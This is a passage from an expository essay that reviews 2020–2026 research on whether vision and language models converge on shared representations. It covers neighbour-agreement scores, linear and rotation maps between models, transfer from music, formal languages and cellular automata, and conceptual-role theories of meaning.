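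Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found problems with both studies. In their comparisons of vision and language models, about 88% of the shared tree links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local measure. They also showed that the correction for chance can remove or reverse a trend. The correction subtracts a level set mainly by the layers where chance similarity is highest, and these may not be the layers with the best real score. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, it turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, the trend kept its direction. All these studies therefore support some agreement between models about neighbours, but it remains open whether models also converge in their overall arrangement of items.

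### Larger collections and better captions

In a set of 1,024 pictures, a photograph's ten nearest neighbours may have little in common with it, because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million items, and the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above the chance score of less than 0.000001, but it means the two models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred.

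One of their examples shows how this happens, with two reasonable but different matches for a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour is another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car, whatever its pose.

Part of the fall in the score comes from how it is measured. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 items, but 1% of 15 million items is 150,000. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable. Shi and colleagues also attribute the fall at least partly to this change of scale. But a harder test can't explain the whole fall, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

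Koepke and colleagues conclude that models of pictures and models of text form the same broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Their ImageNet results fit this conclusion less well. As a percentage of the agreement between vision models, agreement between vision and language models was 77% to 85% for the order of similarities within a category, about as high as for the relations between category averages (about 84%). It was only 51% to 58% for the order of similarities across the whole collection. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

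They also tested whether better language models still match vision models more closely. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, recent models didn't continue the trend that Huh and colleagues had found. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) suggests that poor captions hid the trend. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with long, careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut these descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Ability at mathematical word problems didn't correlate significantly with similarity to a vision model.

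| Models compared | Items | Shared neighbours (*k* = 10) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language, Wikipedia captions | 1,024 | 0.135 | Koepke and colleagues |
| Vision and language, web captions | 15 million | 0.008 | Koepke and colleagues |
| Vision and language, careful captions | 1,024 | above 0.3 | *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* |
| Two vision models or two language models | 1,024 | about 0.5 | *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* |

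Better captions clearly raise the score, but this study used only 1,024 items at a time, so it doesn't show that better captions would restore the finer agreement missing from the larger collections.

The score above 0.3 was also higher than the score for CLIP's picture and text networks, although CLIP had learned to match each picture with its caption. CLIP can pick out the right caption for a photograph, but a vision model and a language model trained separately can't do this until someone connects them, even if they largely agree on which things are alike. So this kind of agreement is different from recognising that a sentence describes a picture.

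### Connecting the models with a linear map

Merullo and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, trained a single linear layer to convert an image encoder's output into input for a language model, which then had to write a caption. They left the encoder and the language model unchanged. They reasoned that such a simple layer should be enough to connect the two networks if both represent visual concepts with a similar structure. Huh and colleagues report that this method performed well at writing captions and answering questions about pictures.

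In a linear layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The layer can rotate, stretch and mix the encoder's activations, but it can't separate lemons from limes if the encoder's output doesn't distinguish them. Still, a layer that converts 1,000 numbers into 4,000 has 4 million weights, and training on captioned pictures can adjust them to link the encoder's pattern for lemons to the language model's pattern for "lemon". If the trained layer succeeds, this shows that the two patterns are easy to connect, but it doesn't show that they were connected before training.

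The choice of encoder also matters, because an encoder trained on captions could have got the matching structure from language. Merullo and colleagues used one such encoder, CLIP, which they expected to be easier to connect because of its training on captions. They therefore also used three versions of BEIT: one that learned from pictures alone, one trained further on labelled categories, and one with random weights. The random version shows how well the language model can do by writing plausible captions without useful information about the picture.

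Captions may not be essential, since Fan and colleagues' Web-DINO, which was trained without them, also supported good answers about pictures. But they trained the language model too, so this doesn't show that a linear map would be enough. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* cites a 2025 study closer to the original design. That study connected separately trained vision and language models using small added layers and limited paired data, and the combination outperformed CLIP.

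A rotation is a stricter test than a general linear map because it can't stretch anything. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a method that finds a vector for each word, which is the change in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The researchers used only some of the words to fit one rotation between the word vectors of two models. They then took a word's vector from a language model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the part of a vision-language model that processes pictures. The second model then reported a different object in the region of the picture where they had added the vector, but not elsewhere.

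This is stronger evidence than a neighbour score because it shows that the matching vectors affect what the second model does. It resembles the rotation that let a network trained on ordinary Othello produce legal moves in Iago's scrambled labels. But the vision-language model learned from language and answers in words, so the experiment can't show that pictures alone would produce matching vectors.

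### Learning from music and code before language

Models trained on different kinds of data may also handle sequences in similar ways. Researchers test this by training a network on one kind of data and measuring whether this training helps it on another.

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sequence one token at a time, on music or Java code, then tested the networks on natural language. Both kinds of training improved the results, although neither shared any vocabulary with the test language. To find out what kind of structure might help, the researchers also trained networks on two artificial languages made of paired symbols, one in which the pairs nested inside each other, as in "( [ ] )", and one without a nested structure.

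*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit for a larger model. Hu and colleagues trained a transformer with 1 billion parameters on a formal language and then on ordinary text. A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as all correctly nested brackets. The transformer reached the same average penalty on ordinary text as a model trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of text alone, but with 33% fewer tokens in total. Attention heads that formed during the first stage remained crucial to its performance on grammar tests, which suggests that the network reused specific parts rather than just starting from better-adjusted weights.

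Cellular automata, grids such as the Game of Life, provide data that are even less like language. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network determines how the cells update. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that training on such grids before text lowered perplexity on web text by up to 8.6% for a model with 400 million parameters and by 5.8% for one with 3 billion. Perplexity on mathematical text and code fell by 4% to 5%.

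The researchers also tried giving the models extra natural language in the first stage instead. With the same number of tokens and amount of computation, the cellular automata helped more. The automata probably gave the models better practice at some general skill, such as inferring a rule from a sequence and applying it. The benefit is unlikely to measure shared meaning, because that would imply that cells switching on and off have more meaning in common with English than other English text does.

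*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) explains the benefit of music in a similar way, suggesting that the transferred attention weights help a model connect distant parts of a sequence. A musical theme may return after a long development, and in "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb has to agree with "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet". A network can use the same mechanism for both, even though the theme and the word "keys" don't mean the same thing.

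### If meaning consists of relations

These arguments assume that shared meaning requires more than shared structure. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute this in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, arguing that meaning arises from conceptual role, the relations between a system's internal states. On their view, nobody can tell from a model's architecture, training data or objective whether it has meanings, so we have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

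*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Piantadosi and Hill's argument that human concepts such as justice, prime number and quark aren't directly grounded in perception either. People learn them largely through other concepts, and text contains many of the relations involved. The argument was meant to defend language models, but it extends naturally to pictures. If a concept is its place in a network of relations, and a vision model and a language model place lemons in the same relations, then they have the same concept to that extent, and the neighbour score leaves out no further fact about meaning.

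Newman's objection to structure applies less strongly to this match than to the scattered books, where we could choose both the pairing and the relation to make the structures match. Here the photographs already come with captions, and each network's distances exist before anyone compares them. The match also largely disappears when researchers shuffle the captions, so not just any two collections would show it.

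The argument shows that shared structure is relevant to meaning, but conceptual role includes much more than similarity. Someone who has the concept of a lemon can infer that a lemon grew on a tree and that its juice will taste sour. A neighbour score doesn't measure whether a model can make these inferences. Two models could also place lemons next to limes for different reasons, one because both fruits are small and oval, and the other because recipes mention them together. The models would then have the same neighbours for lemons but differ in what follows from something being a lemon.

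Some evidence, all of it from language models, suggests that models with similar activations can reason differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were also more similar to each other (0.864 on the CKA scale) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design. Differences in reasoning matter under a conceptual-role theory, because how a system uses a concept is part of the concept's role.

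The disagreements between vision and language models also matter under this theory. If relations determine meaning, different relations mean different concepts, and the results from 15 million items suggest that the two kinds of model have concepts that overlap but are not the same.

Piantadosi and Hill's account is most convincing for concepts such as "justice" and "prime number". But no photograph shows these plainly, so comparisons between pictures and captions can hardly include them. These comparisons mostly test concepts like "lemon", where perception is most likely to add something that the relations between words leave out.
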